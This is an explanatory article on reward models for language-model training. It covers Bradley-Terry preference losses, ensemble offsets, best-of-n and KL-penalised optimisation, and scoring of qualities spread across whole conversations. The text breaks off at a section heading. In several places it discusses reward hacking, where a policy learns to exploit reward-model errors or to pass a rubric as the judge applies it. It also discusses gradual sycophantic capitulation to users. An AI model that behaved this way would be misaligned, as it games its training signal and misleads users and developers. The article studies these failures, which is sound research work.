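# Reward model ensembles and multi-dimensional preference labels for qualities that span many turns

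## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a text written by a language model and returns a single number measuring how good the text is. Developers train it on judgments, by people or another AI system, about which of two texts is better. They then use its scores to improve the language model, called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it did much to turn text predictors into assistants that follow instructions.

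Most reward models score one assistant message at a time, but some qualities people want in an assistant can't be judged from a single message. An assistant can contradict in its twentieth message what it told the user in its third, drift into flattery so slowly that no one message looks bad, or open most of its answers with the same word. Researchers have tried to capture such qualities with reward models that score whole conversations, with labels that rate several named qualities separately, and with ensembles, in which several reward models score the same text and a formula combines their scores. All of these approaches build on the same basic method.

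### From a comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of 21 language models. A person asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model from Google, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that the president is Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advises checking recent sources. The person prefers GPT-4's answer.

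A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$. The labeler only has to choose between the two replies, which is often much easier than grading them or writing an ideal one.

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and served to rank items by paired comparison long before language models. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

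$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa reply 2.0 and the Zuma reply 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the implied probability that a person picks the Ramaphosa reply is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73. A difference of 3 would give about 0.95, and equal scores would give 0.5.

Training adjusts the network until the choices that people actually made become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the loss

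$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

For the pair above, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the person had picked Zuma, the loss would be about 1.31, and a training step would push the two scores towards each other. The strength of the push is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has very little effect on training.

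To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that turns the internal representation of the prompt and reply into one number. They normally train all the parameters. Liu and colleagues note that training only the linear layer would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two representations.

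*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a reward model trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this. Two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If every pair were equally hard, that rate would mean that about 84% of labellers side with the majority on each pair, which corresponds to a true score gap of only about 1.6.

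### The constant that comparisons leave open

Add the same number $C(x)$ to the scores of both replies, and it cancels:

$$[r(x,y_1) + C(x)] - [r(x,y_2) + C(x)] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Scores of 2.0 and 1.0, of 102 and 101, or of −3 and −4 all give a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, because adding the same constant to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. The constant can also differ from one prompt to the next, so preference pairs determine only the differences in score between replies to the same prompt.

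This shift is harmless when a single reward model is used on one prompt at a time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states in two lemmas that such a shift changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy under the training objective described below. The InstructGPT team did subtract a bias from their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but a single bias sets only the overall level and doesn't change the variation from prompt to prompt.

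Problems begin when someone compares scores from several models. In a hypothetical example with three reward models, A and B each score the Ramaphosa reply one point higher than the Zuma reply, while C scores the Zuma reply one point higher.

| | Ramaphosa, raw | Zuma, raw | Ramaphosa, centred | Zuma, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Model B | −3.0 | −4.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
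| Model C | 5.0 | 6.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | −3.0 | −4.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Median | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A cautious designer might give each reply the lowest of its three scores, so that a low score from one model is enough to hold a reply back. On the raw scores, the minimum always comes from B, so C's lower score for the Ramaphosa reply has no effect. Subtracting 15 from both of C's scores leaves C's loss unchanged, but the minimum then comes from C and the Zuma reply wins. The result therefore depends on the constant offset in each model's scores, which training doesn't determine.

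Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, a study of reward model ensembles, conclude that the median and the minimum are meaningless under these conditions, and they add a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. As a loss to minimise, it reads

$$L_{\text{reg}}(r) = L(r) + \eta \,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2\big],$$

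with $\eta$ a small positive number. (The paper prints the term with a plus sign after a log-likelihood, which is a quantity to maximise; the plus belongs with a loss.) The original loss depends only on the difference between the scores and the new term only on their sum, so with one pair per prompt the two do not compete. With several pairs per prompt the sums cannot all vanish at once, which is one reason to keep $\eta$ small. The right half of the table gives the result. The minimum is now a tie, a fair summary of a split panel, and the median follows the majority. Reward models that learn from labels on single outputs, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", have no free constant and need no such repair.

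The constant also matters for conversations, even with only one reward model. Suppose someone scores every reply in two conversations and compares the totals. Each reply's score includes a constant that depends on the history before it, and two conversations that diverge early share almost none of these constants. A difference in totals, such as 14 against 11, could therefore come entirely from the constants. The network uses the same parameters for every prompt, which probably limits how much the constants vary in practice, but the loss does not constrain them. Centring does not solve this, because it gives a pair of replies late in a bad conversation the same average score as a pair in a good one.

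### Picking the best of several samples

The simpler way to use a reward model doesn't change the policy's parameters. The policy generates $n$ replies to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the reply with the highest score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes this best-of-$n$ procedure as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". It takes more compute per answer, because the policy generates $n$ replies instead of one.

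Selection changes the distribution of what comes out, and researchers measure the change by KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the one before any selection or training, and $\pi$ is the new distribution. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-$n$ the 2020 paper gave the divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and many later papers repeated the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound:

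$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The bound is 0.64 nats at $n = 4$, about 1.84 at $n = 16$, and about 3.17 at $n = 64$, so each further step away from the reference requires multiplying the number of samples.

Their counterexample to the equality can be applied to the South African question. Suppose the policy has only two possible replies, Ramaphosa and Zuma, each with probability one half, and the reward model scores Ramaphosa higher. With 16 samples, Zuma is selected only if every sample is Zuma, a chance of 1 in 65,536. The resulting policy's distance from the original is about $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. More samples can never push the distance above $\log 2$, but the formula grows without limit.

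The formula is accurate when every reply is improbable, so that the samples rarely include the same reply twice. If no reply has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is $480\delta$ at $n = 16$. Long free-form answers are usually improbable enough for the formula to be accurate, but two-word answers to factual questions often are not.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected reply can outscore a fresh draw from the reference policy at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 94% at $n = 16$. This is because the fresh draw and the $n$ candidates are $n+1$ draws from the same distribution, so the fresh one has a one in $n+1$ chance of being the highest.

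### Training the policy against the score

The other use changes the policy itself. Reinforcement learning has the policy write replies, scores them, and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

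The number $\beta$ sets the price of each nat. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ back in. For each prompt the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

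In the running example, the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, and the reward model scores Ramaphosa 2.0 and Zuma 1.0. Training multiplies the odds of Ramaphosa over Zuma by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the trained policy answers Ramaphosa 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 88% at $\beta = 0.5$, and practically always at $\beta = 0.1$. The size of the score gap therefore affects the trained policy, whereas best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking. Adding $C(x)$ to every score doesn't change the trained policy, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which $Z(x)$ divides out.

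Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also explain that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This would happen even with a perfect reward, because the plain objective does not reward variety. When the reward is imperfect, the penalty also helps keep the policy near the texts on which the reward model is reliable. It only partly succeeds because, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, it does not correct the reward model's errors, and a policy trained for long enough tends to find them.

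In practice, training only approximates the optimum. In the common implementation described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward score arrives once, at the end of the reply, while the KL penalty applies at every token (word fragment). A popular recent algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Subtracting this average again removes $C(x)$. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of GRPO with 16 replies per prompt. Rafailov and colleagues skip the separate reward model. They solve the closed form for $r$, substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the unknown $Z(x)$ cancels, and train the policy directly on preference pairs.

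### Other sources of reward in 2026

The $r$ in the objective need not come from human preferences. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the output against a known answer or a set of software tests. For the South African question, it might return 1 if the reply contains the right name and 0 otherwise. Baldo and colleagues describe such checks as the present standard, because a policy can be optimised against them for much longer than against preference models. They work best in mathematics and programming. For open-ended tasks, many developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that a language model judge checks one by one. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward, which is the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets. With weight 3 on the correct name and weight 1 on a warning that the information may be out of date, GPT-4's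 reply scores 1.0, a bare "Cyril Ramaphosa" scores 0.75, and "Jacob Zuma" scores 0. One weakness of rubrics is that the policy learns to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still classes them as proxies for quality.

Preference reward models are no longer central to this mix, but they are still useful. Baldo and colleagues argue that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while preferences can carry information that is hard to write down, as in their two test cases, clinical counselling and creative writing. That seems right, though benchmark scores were falling by the end of their own runs with a preference model alone. The alternatives also use preference pairs. For example, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses them to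 train both the model that writes the rubrics and the judge that applies them.

### What goes in, and what differs within a pair

In a chat setting, the "prompt" $x$ is the whole conversation so far, so a typical reward model takes the history into account when it scores a reply. For example, the input to the counselling reward model of Baldo and colleagues is the exchange with the patient so far, plus one candidate for the counsellor's next message.

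*MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) observes that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs or final-turn pairs, which are pairs of longer conversations that are identical except for the last reply. The Bradley-Terry loss would work just as well on two conversations that differ throughout, and *MUSIC* defines it in that form, but such pairs are scarce.

Suppose the question about the president comes late in a conversation in which the assistant has already confidently named Zuma and dismissed a correction. In a final-turn pair, both candidates follow that history. The reward model can learn from the label to penalize a final reply that fits poorly with the earlier messages, for instance because it changes the answer without admitting the earlier mistake. But the label gives no information about whether the earlier messages were themselves poor, because they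 add the same amount to both scores, and that amount is absorbed into $C(x)$.

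## What makes a quality non-local

A quality of a reply is non-local if a judge needs other parts of the conversation to assess it. For example, checking whether a reply contradicts an earlier one requires reading both, whereas checking its grammar requires only the reply itself.

Write $v$ for the part of the world that a scorer receives as input. The scorer can measure a quality $q$ reliably only if any two cases that look the same to it also have the same quality:

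$$v(a) = v(b) \;\Rightarrow\; q(a) = q(b).$$

One pair of cases that breaks the condition shows that the input is too narrow. A quality is non-local if such a pair exists when the input is a single reply. A scorer may still estimate the quality well from clues that usually accompany it, but those clues don't determine it.

| Quality | Input the scorer needs | Pair that defeats a narrower input |
|---|---|---|
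| Grammar | The reply | None |
| Self-contradiction, repetition | The reply and its history | The same reply after two different histories |
| Gradual capitulation to the user, success of advice | The whole conversation, sometimes also its aftermath | The same opening with two different continuations |
| A stock opening in most replies | Many conversations | The same conversation from two policies, one of which always opens this way |

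Detecting most of the faults that remain in fluent models requires the conversation history. For *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) read 100 synthetic dialogues by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and found one typo, but 14% of the replies contradicted or ignored earlier content, and 8% repeated it. The type of fault doesn't determine whether a reader needs the history, though. In one of their examples, a speaker worries that no new job will pay as much as her current one, and adds in the same message that her current job pays badly. GPT-4 flagged this as a contradiction (a weak one, since people can fear losing even a low salary), and a reader can spot it without any history.

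Judging capitulation requires looking at more turns. Suppose a user wants approval for a business plan, and the assistant first calls it unworkable, then risky, then promising, and after a dozen rounds excellent, although the user never offered a new argument. At the fourth reply, a scorer with the history can see only that the assistant has softened a little, which a sensible assistant would also do after being too harsh. The later replies show whether the softening stopped. By the last reply, the history contains nearly the whole shift, but labels on final-turn pairs don't measure it.

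Even the full transcript isn't enough to judge some qualities, because they depend on what happens after the conversation. Two people can have the same conversation about a leaking tap, word for word, and only one of them ends up with a fixed tap. Hindsight feedback, which people give once they know the outcome, is one way to assess these qualities.

### A contradiction in the seventh reply

For example, a user plans a weekend on an island in a conversation with ten assistant replies. In the second reply, the assistant says the ferry doesn't run on Sundays. In the seventh, it gives an itinerary with a return ferry on Sunday afternoon. Every reply is clear and friendly, and a rater who sees each one on its own gives it 4 out of 5. The average is 4.0, the same as for a conversation without a contradiction.

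A rater who also sees the history might give the seventh reply a 2, which lowers the average to 3.8. A consistent conversation with two slightly dull replies, rated 3 each, also averages 3.8. So averaging can hide the contradiction even when the label on the seventh reply is right.

The history shows that the two replies disagree, but not which is wrong. If the ferry does run on Sundays, the mistake was in the second reply, which still gets a 4 because its history ends before the contradiction arises. It is also unclear how to rate replies eight to ten, which build on the faulty itinerary. Mendonça and colleagues found that annotators struggled to rate a reply when earlier replies had problems, so they used only the first flagged reply of a dialogue as a flawed example in their validation.

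Someone who reads all ten replies can consider how the conversation ended. A 2 for the whole conversation seems fair if the user leaves with a plan to take a ferry that doesn't exist, but a 4 may be fairer if the user notices at once and the assistant corrects the plan. Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues (2023) give an example of such a repair in *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs*. A user asks a voice assistant for the score of the Giants game and hears about the New York football team. The user explains that they meant the San Francisco baseball team, and the assistant gives that team's last result and next fixture. Although the first reply failed, these Amazon researchers count the dialogue as good because people misunderstand and correct each other all the time.

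### Splitting the whole into parts

There is a neat argument that none of this calls for anything beyond scores for single replies. Let $F(h_t)$ be the score of the conversation up to and including reply $t$, and credit each reply with the change it makes. In the sum, every intermediate term cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[F(h_t) - F(h_{t-1})\big] = F(h_T) - F(h_0).$$

In the ferry conversation, $F$ might start at 0, gain 0.5 with each of the first six replies, drop by 1.6 at the seventh, and gain 0.2 with each of the last three. The credits add up to $3.0 - 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.0$, which is the rating of the whole conversation.

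The identity holds for any $F$. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) applied it in *RUDDER* to tasks whose reward arrives only at the end. Their network predicts the final reward at every step, and each action receives the change in that prediction as its reward. They proved that redistributing the reward along the sequence leaves the best policies unchanged.

Dong, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Turns Matter*, apply the same idea to a model that watches a video and decides at each moment whether to speak. They score every prefix of the interaction as if the model stayed silent from then on. Their reward includes a penalty for the share of replies that repeat earlier information, and this share is not a sum over replies. If one reply in four was redundant, the share is 0.25, and a fifth reply with new information lowers it to 0.20. Since the penalty has a weight of 2, the fifth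 reply gains 0.1 in reward just for diluting the earlier redundancy. This credit is odd, but the rewards still add up to the correct total.

The sum is exact only for plain one-step differences. *TRACE* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, spreads credit over several steps with discounting so that actions whose benefits come later also receive some credit, but the credits no longer add up to the exact total.

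The objection is mathematically correct, but the difficulty now lies in computing $F$. To give the seventh reply −1.6, $F$ needs the second reply in its input and must have been trained to penalize contradictions. A scorer that receives only the seventh reply returns 4, and no way of adding up such scores can reveal the contradiction.

$F$ must also work on unfinished conversations. If developers train a network on ratings of complete conversations, its score for one that stops at the fourth reply may mean very little. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem because silence is a legal action in their task, so every prefix has a natural completion. In *RUDDER*, $F(h_4)$ is a forecast of the final score, not a rating of the first four replies. An ordinary reward model doesn't supply $F$, because the free constant $C(x)$ means its scores for replies to different histories can't be compared.

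Human raters who judge each step separately can miss small declines that add up. If the assistant makes ten concessions about the business plan and each lowers the quality by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, the total drop is 3 points. A rater who gives whole-number scores would probably record no change at any step.

Choosing each reply for its own credit alone is a mistake, even when the per-reply credits are good. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) studies systems that pick which of several language models answers next. Each reply's reward is the part of the dialogue's checklist that it newly completes, so the rewards add up to the final completion score. Picking the highest immediate reward is still short-sighted, because each reply influences what the user says next. The task would split into separate single-turn problems only if the user's messages did not depend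 on the conversation.

The split does help decide which replies to reinforce. An attempt might gain 3 points early and then lose 0.5 through a redundant last reply. If the group average is 1, the attempt's total of 2.5 is above average, so ordinary GRPO reinforces every reply in it, including the redundant one. Dong and colleagues instead compare attempts by what they gain from a given turn onward. The last reply then scores −0.5, and if the other attempts average zero from that turn, training discourages it.

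### Ratings of conversations and ratings of replies

The telescoping credits start from a score for the whole conversation, but evaluators have often started from the replies, rating each one and treating the average as a rating of the conversation. Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, tested this approach on 687 spoken conversations between members of the public and a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. The users rated their own conversations from 1 to 5. Later an annotator marked each reply as acceptable or not and rated the whole conversation. The average mark tracked the annotator's overall rating reasonably well, but not the user's.

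The fuller paper, *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022), reports the correlations as 0.50 with the annotator's rating and 0.16 with the user's. The paper suggests that users of a spoken system forget earlier turns, while annotators can reread them, and that annotators working from a transcript miss the tone of voice. A model estimated the sentiment of the user's utterances partly from their sound, and the average correlated at 0.38 with the user's rating.

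The 0.50 probably overstates how closely ratings of single replies track ratings of the whole conversation. The annotators who gave the overall ratings had just marked the individual replies, so some of the agreement may only reflect their own consistency. The 0.16 doesn't have this problem, and it is very low. Even a reward model that perfectly reproduced the annotators' marks on single replies would predict these users' satisfaction poorly.

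A plain average also ignores the order of replies. The 2021 paper reports that later turns affect the overall rating more, and Komma and colleagues tested several rules that account for this. The task was to detect dialogues that expert annotators had rated 3 or lower out of 5. An existing model estimated the probability that each turn was defective. Four simple rules combined these probabilities, and a fifth method was trained on 2,855 dialogues with whole-conversation labels. The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect), which combine the share of flagged dialogues that were bad with the share of bad dialogues that were detected.

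| Method | Familiar tasks (714 dialogues) | New shopping task (105 dialogues) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of turn scores | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Average with rising weights | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Last turn only | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Alarm if the average or the last turn is bad | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Model trained on whole-conversation labels | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The plain average caught only 54% of the bad dialogues in the familiar tasks. A dialogue with one turn at 0.9 and three at 0.1 averages 0.3, which is below the alarm threshold of 0.5. The average of 3.8 hides the ferry contradiction in a similar way.

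The last turn alone did better than the average on familiar tasks and much worse on shopping. The familiar dialogues had only about 2.6 exchanges each, compared with nearly five for shopping, so the last exchange made up more of the conversation. The topic changed too, so length may not be the reason, but "later turns matter more" looks like a poor general rule for long conversations. The trained model's lead may come partly from calibration, since the simple rules all used a fixed threshold. It kept a lead on shopping, but that test had only 105 dialogues. Similarly, *FineD-Eval* (2022) found that automatic metrics that use the whole dialogue matched human ratings of dialogues better than metrics built for single turns.

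Another rule is to score the conversation by its worst turn. In the ferry conversation this gives 2, compared with 3.8 for the average and 4 for the last reply. If the user goes home with the wrong plan, 2 is the best of the three scores.

Scoring a dialogue by its lowest-rated turn penalizes long conversations. Mendonça and colleagues had GPT-4 rate about 12 turns per dialogue. If each turn independently had a 10% chance of scoring 2 or less, 72% of dialogues would contain at least one such turn, and the share would rise with length. Rating errors add to the problem, because a single false flag can set the minimum. Human checkers accepted 86% of the problems that GPT-4 flagged, so about one flag in seven was doubtful. The minimum also gives the Giants dialogue a low score for a misunderstanding that took one sentence to clear up. It is better suited to faults that nothing later in the conversation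 repairs.

### Habits that span many conversations

A single reply that opens with "Certainly" is not a problem, but users will find it tiresome if an assistant opens most of its replies that way. A scorer given one whole conversation can penalise repeated openings within that conversation, but it cannot penalise a habit of opening every new conversation the same way.

The reason is that the expected reward is linear in the policy's distribution over outputs:

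$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y).$$

Suppose replies with the stock opening score $a$, replies without it score $b$, and the policy uses the opening in a share $p$ of its replies. Then

$$J = b + p\,(a - b).$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, the best share is 1, and if $a$ is smaller, the best share is 0. If they are equal, every share is equally good. No choice of $a$ and $b$ gives a share of one tenth a higher reward than both nine tenths and zero.

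The same holds for tasks with many steps. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the expected return as the dot product of two vectors, one with the rewards and one with how often the policy takes each action in each state. The expected value of a reward for complete conversations is linear too, in the distribution over conversations.

Differences between prompts help a little. Suppose "Certainly" adds 0.2 to the score on the 30% of prompts that ask for a favour and lowers it on the rest. A penalty of less than 0.2 per use leaves the share of responses with the word at 30%, and a larger penalty brings it to zero. At exactly 0.2, the benefit and the penalty cancel, so any share up to 30% is optimal. If the benefit varied smoothly from prompt to prompt, some penalty would produce a 10% share, but developers would have to measure the share to find that penalty, and search again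 whenever the prompts changed.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the same difficulty with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place. Choosing between the available moves by coin flip solves the task, yet no fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees that the agent learns to do so. They therefore keep adjusting the weights, even after training. The weight on a region rises when the agent has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent more than enough. Under fairly standard assumptions, they prove that the agent then meets its quotas in the long run. For the stock opening, the penalty would depend on how often the phrase has occurred recently across many conversations.

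The KL penalty changes the argument because it is not linear in the policy. The closed form for the optimal policy shows that a fine of $\lambda$ on the phrase multiplies its odds on each prompt by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy opens 60% of its replies to every prompt with the phrase, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reward does not otherwise depend on the phrase. A fine of 0.26 then lowers the odds from 1.5 to about 0.11, or a 10% share of replies. A fixed reward combined with the KL penalty can therefore meet a quota, but the right fine depends on how often the reference policy uses the phrase. The same fine would reduce a 90% share to 40% and a 30% share to 3%.

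Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, turn this into a method. They distinguish pointwise constraints, which every output must satisfy, from distributional ones, which apply to the outputs taken together. In their example, all texts should be about sports and half of them should mention a female character. Among all distributions that meet the constraints, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model $a$. When all the constraints are distributional, the solution typically has the form

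$$p(x) \propto a(x)\, e^{\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(x)},$$

where $\phi_i(x)$ is 1 if text $x$ has feature $i$ and 0 otherwise. This is the same exponential form as the best policy under a KL penalty. To find the weights $\lambda_i$, they sample texts from the original model and adjust the weights until the reweighted sample has the desired shares. They then train a policy to match the resulting distribution. As Korbak and colleagues point out, this last step is no longer reward maximisation, because it averages over the target distribution and not over the policy's own outputs.

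Without such measurements, the KL penalty protects only crudely against habits. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. But the penalty pulls every frequency towards the reference policy's, so if the reference policy already says "Certainly" too often, the penalty resists the correction. Fairly small errors in the reward can also overcome it. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward model that scores the phrase 0.2 too high raises its share from 10% to 45%. The counselling policy of Baldo and colleagues came to open most of its replies with "Okay".

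A scorer that receives replies from two separate conversations at once can express the quota directly. Suppose the opening adds 0.2 to a reply's score. The scorer averages the two scores and subtracts 1 if both replies use the opening. If a share $p$ of replies use the opening, the expected score changes by $0.2p - p^2$, which is highest at $p = 0.1$.

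## Reward models that score whole conversations

A reward model that accepts a whole conversation as input may not have been trained to evaluate one. Most public preference data consists of single-turn and final-turn pairs, whose labels don't measure the quality of the earlier messages in a conversation.

Li and colleagues describe Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, which was used to train several leading reward models, as typical of preference datasets because its paired conversations differ only in the final reply. Pairs that differ throughout would help, but people need much longer to compare two long conversations than two replies. The team therefore had a language model write such pairs, using a method they named MUSIC.

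### Synthetic pairs with planted faults

MUSIC cuts off a conversation from the Skywork set after a randomly chosen turn, then continues two copies of it separately for up to five exchanges. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro writes both sides, starting each exchange with the user's next question. In the copy that will become the preferred conversation, it then answers as an assistant normally would. In the other copy, it follows a hidden prompt to rewrite the user's question into one that is closely related but different in meaning, and to answer the rewritten question well. The transcript includes this answer but omits the rewritten question.

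If the user asks how to stop a kitchen tap dripping, the rewritten question might be how to choose a new kitchen tap. The answer is then fluent and polite but doesn't address what the user asked. The simulated user reacts to it, the next answer also fails to address the user's question, and the two conversations become increasingly different. Nobody has to label the pair, because the method assumes that the degraded copy is worse.

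After dropping conversations longer than 2,048 tokens, the team had about 73,000 original pairs and 31,000 synthetic ones. They trained one copy of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open Google model, on the original pairs as a baseline and another on both sets. Each run took 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, or 160,000 pairs, so each pair was used about 2.2 times in the baseline run and about 1.5 times in the augmented run. Overfitting in the baseline could explain part of the difference between the two models.

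The main test used the two reward models to choose replies in three-turn conversations that began from 1,000 prompts. At each turn, Gemma wrote two, four or eight candidate replies, the reward model picked one, and Gemini wrote the user's next message. Gemini then judged which finished conversation was better, seeing each pair in both orders. On both sets of prompts, it preferred the conversations where the augmented model chose the replies, and the margin generally grew with the number of candidates. Conversations guided by either reward model clearly beat those Gemma wrote without any selection.

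This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the reward model can judge whole conversations. The candidates at each turn share the same history, so in this test the model compares only alternative final turns, never two whole conversations.

The planted fault is also mostly local, since a reader needs only the user's latest question to spot an answer to a different one. A bad copy contains up to five such answers, so its faults span many turns, but the hidden prompt doesn't include instructions to produce contradictions, gradual flattery or repetition. This could explain why the synthetic pairs also helped on RewardBench, a benchmark that mostly tests single-turn judgments. Overall accuracy there rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, and accuracy on reasoning rose from 78.6% to 82.5%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 91.9% to 91.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learned something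 about reasoning from well-structured dialogues. It seems at least as likely that the model improved through practice at noticing answers that miss the question.

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the synthetic pairs, simulated the user in the test and judged the results, so the augmented model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. The 2,048-token limit, roughly 1,500 words, is also restrictive, since a real conversation can exceed it within a few replies.

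### Labels for turns and labels for conversations

Human labels avoid the problem of planted faults. In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected such labels for conversations that mix text and images. AI systems wrote both sides of the conversations, starting from 15,604 opening questions. At each step the team kept several follow-up questions and several answers, so each opening question grew into a tree of conversations that share a beginning and then diverge.

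Annotators first scored each turn from 0 to 3 on four criteria, namely the match between text and images, the quality of the images, coherence with the earlier dialogue, and the quality of the text. They then scored the whole conversation on five others:

- use of the context, where repeating a suggestion that the user has already rejected costs points
- helpfulness and completeness
- recognition of the crucial steps
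- the match between text and images across all turns
- consistency of visual style

The third of these is an example of a non-local quality. If an assistant teaching someone to draw a cat has them colour it before drawing the outline, both replies may be clear, but the lesson still fails. Annotators also chose the better of two turns and the better of two conversations, which gave 32,459 sets of preference labels.

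Chen and colleagues compare two ways to train on these choices, both with the Bradley-Terry loss. Prefix preference compares two candidate replies to the same history, as in a final-turn pair. Chain preference compares two complete conversations, $w^+$ and $w^-$, that share only the opening question $x_1$:

$$L_{\text{chain}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x_1, w^+) - r(x_1, w^-)\big)\big].$$

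Prefix preference leaves a constant in the score undetermined for every history, while chain preference leaves one undetermined only for every opening question. Chain scores are therefore comparable between conversations that start from the same request. But a chain label carries less information about each message, because it identifies the better of two conversations that may differ in ten places without showing which difference mattered.

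The experiments used judges built on Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Training on turn-level preferences worked better, and judges trained directly on conversation-level preferences often missed finer distinctions. Judges trained on one kind of label could also predict the other. Predicting turn-level preferences after training on conversation-level ones was consistently easier than the reverse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the greater stability of people's overall preferences. Another possible reason is that turn-level choices are easier to predict, whatever the training data, because the candidates differ in only one place.

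The team also trained judges on the first few turns and tested them on later ones, with equal amounts of data and compute. Judges trained on more turns predicted later preferences better, but the benefit shrank for turns further from the ones they trained on. Only 42% of the conversations had five or more turns, so these results may not carry over to conversations with fifty.

### Scoring a reply by what follows it

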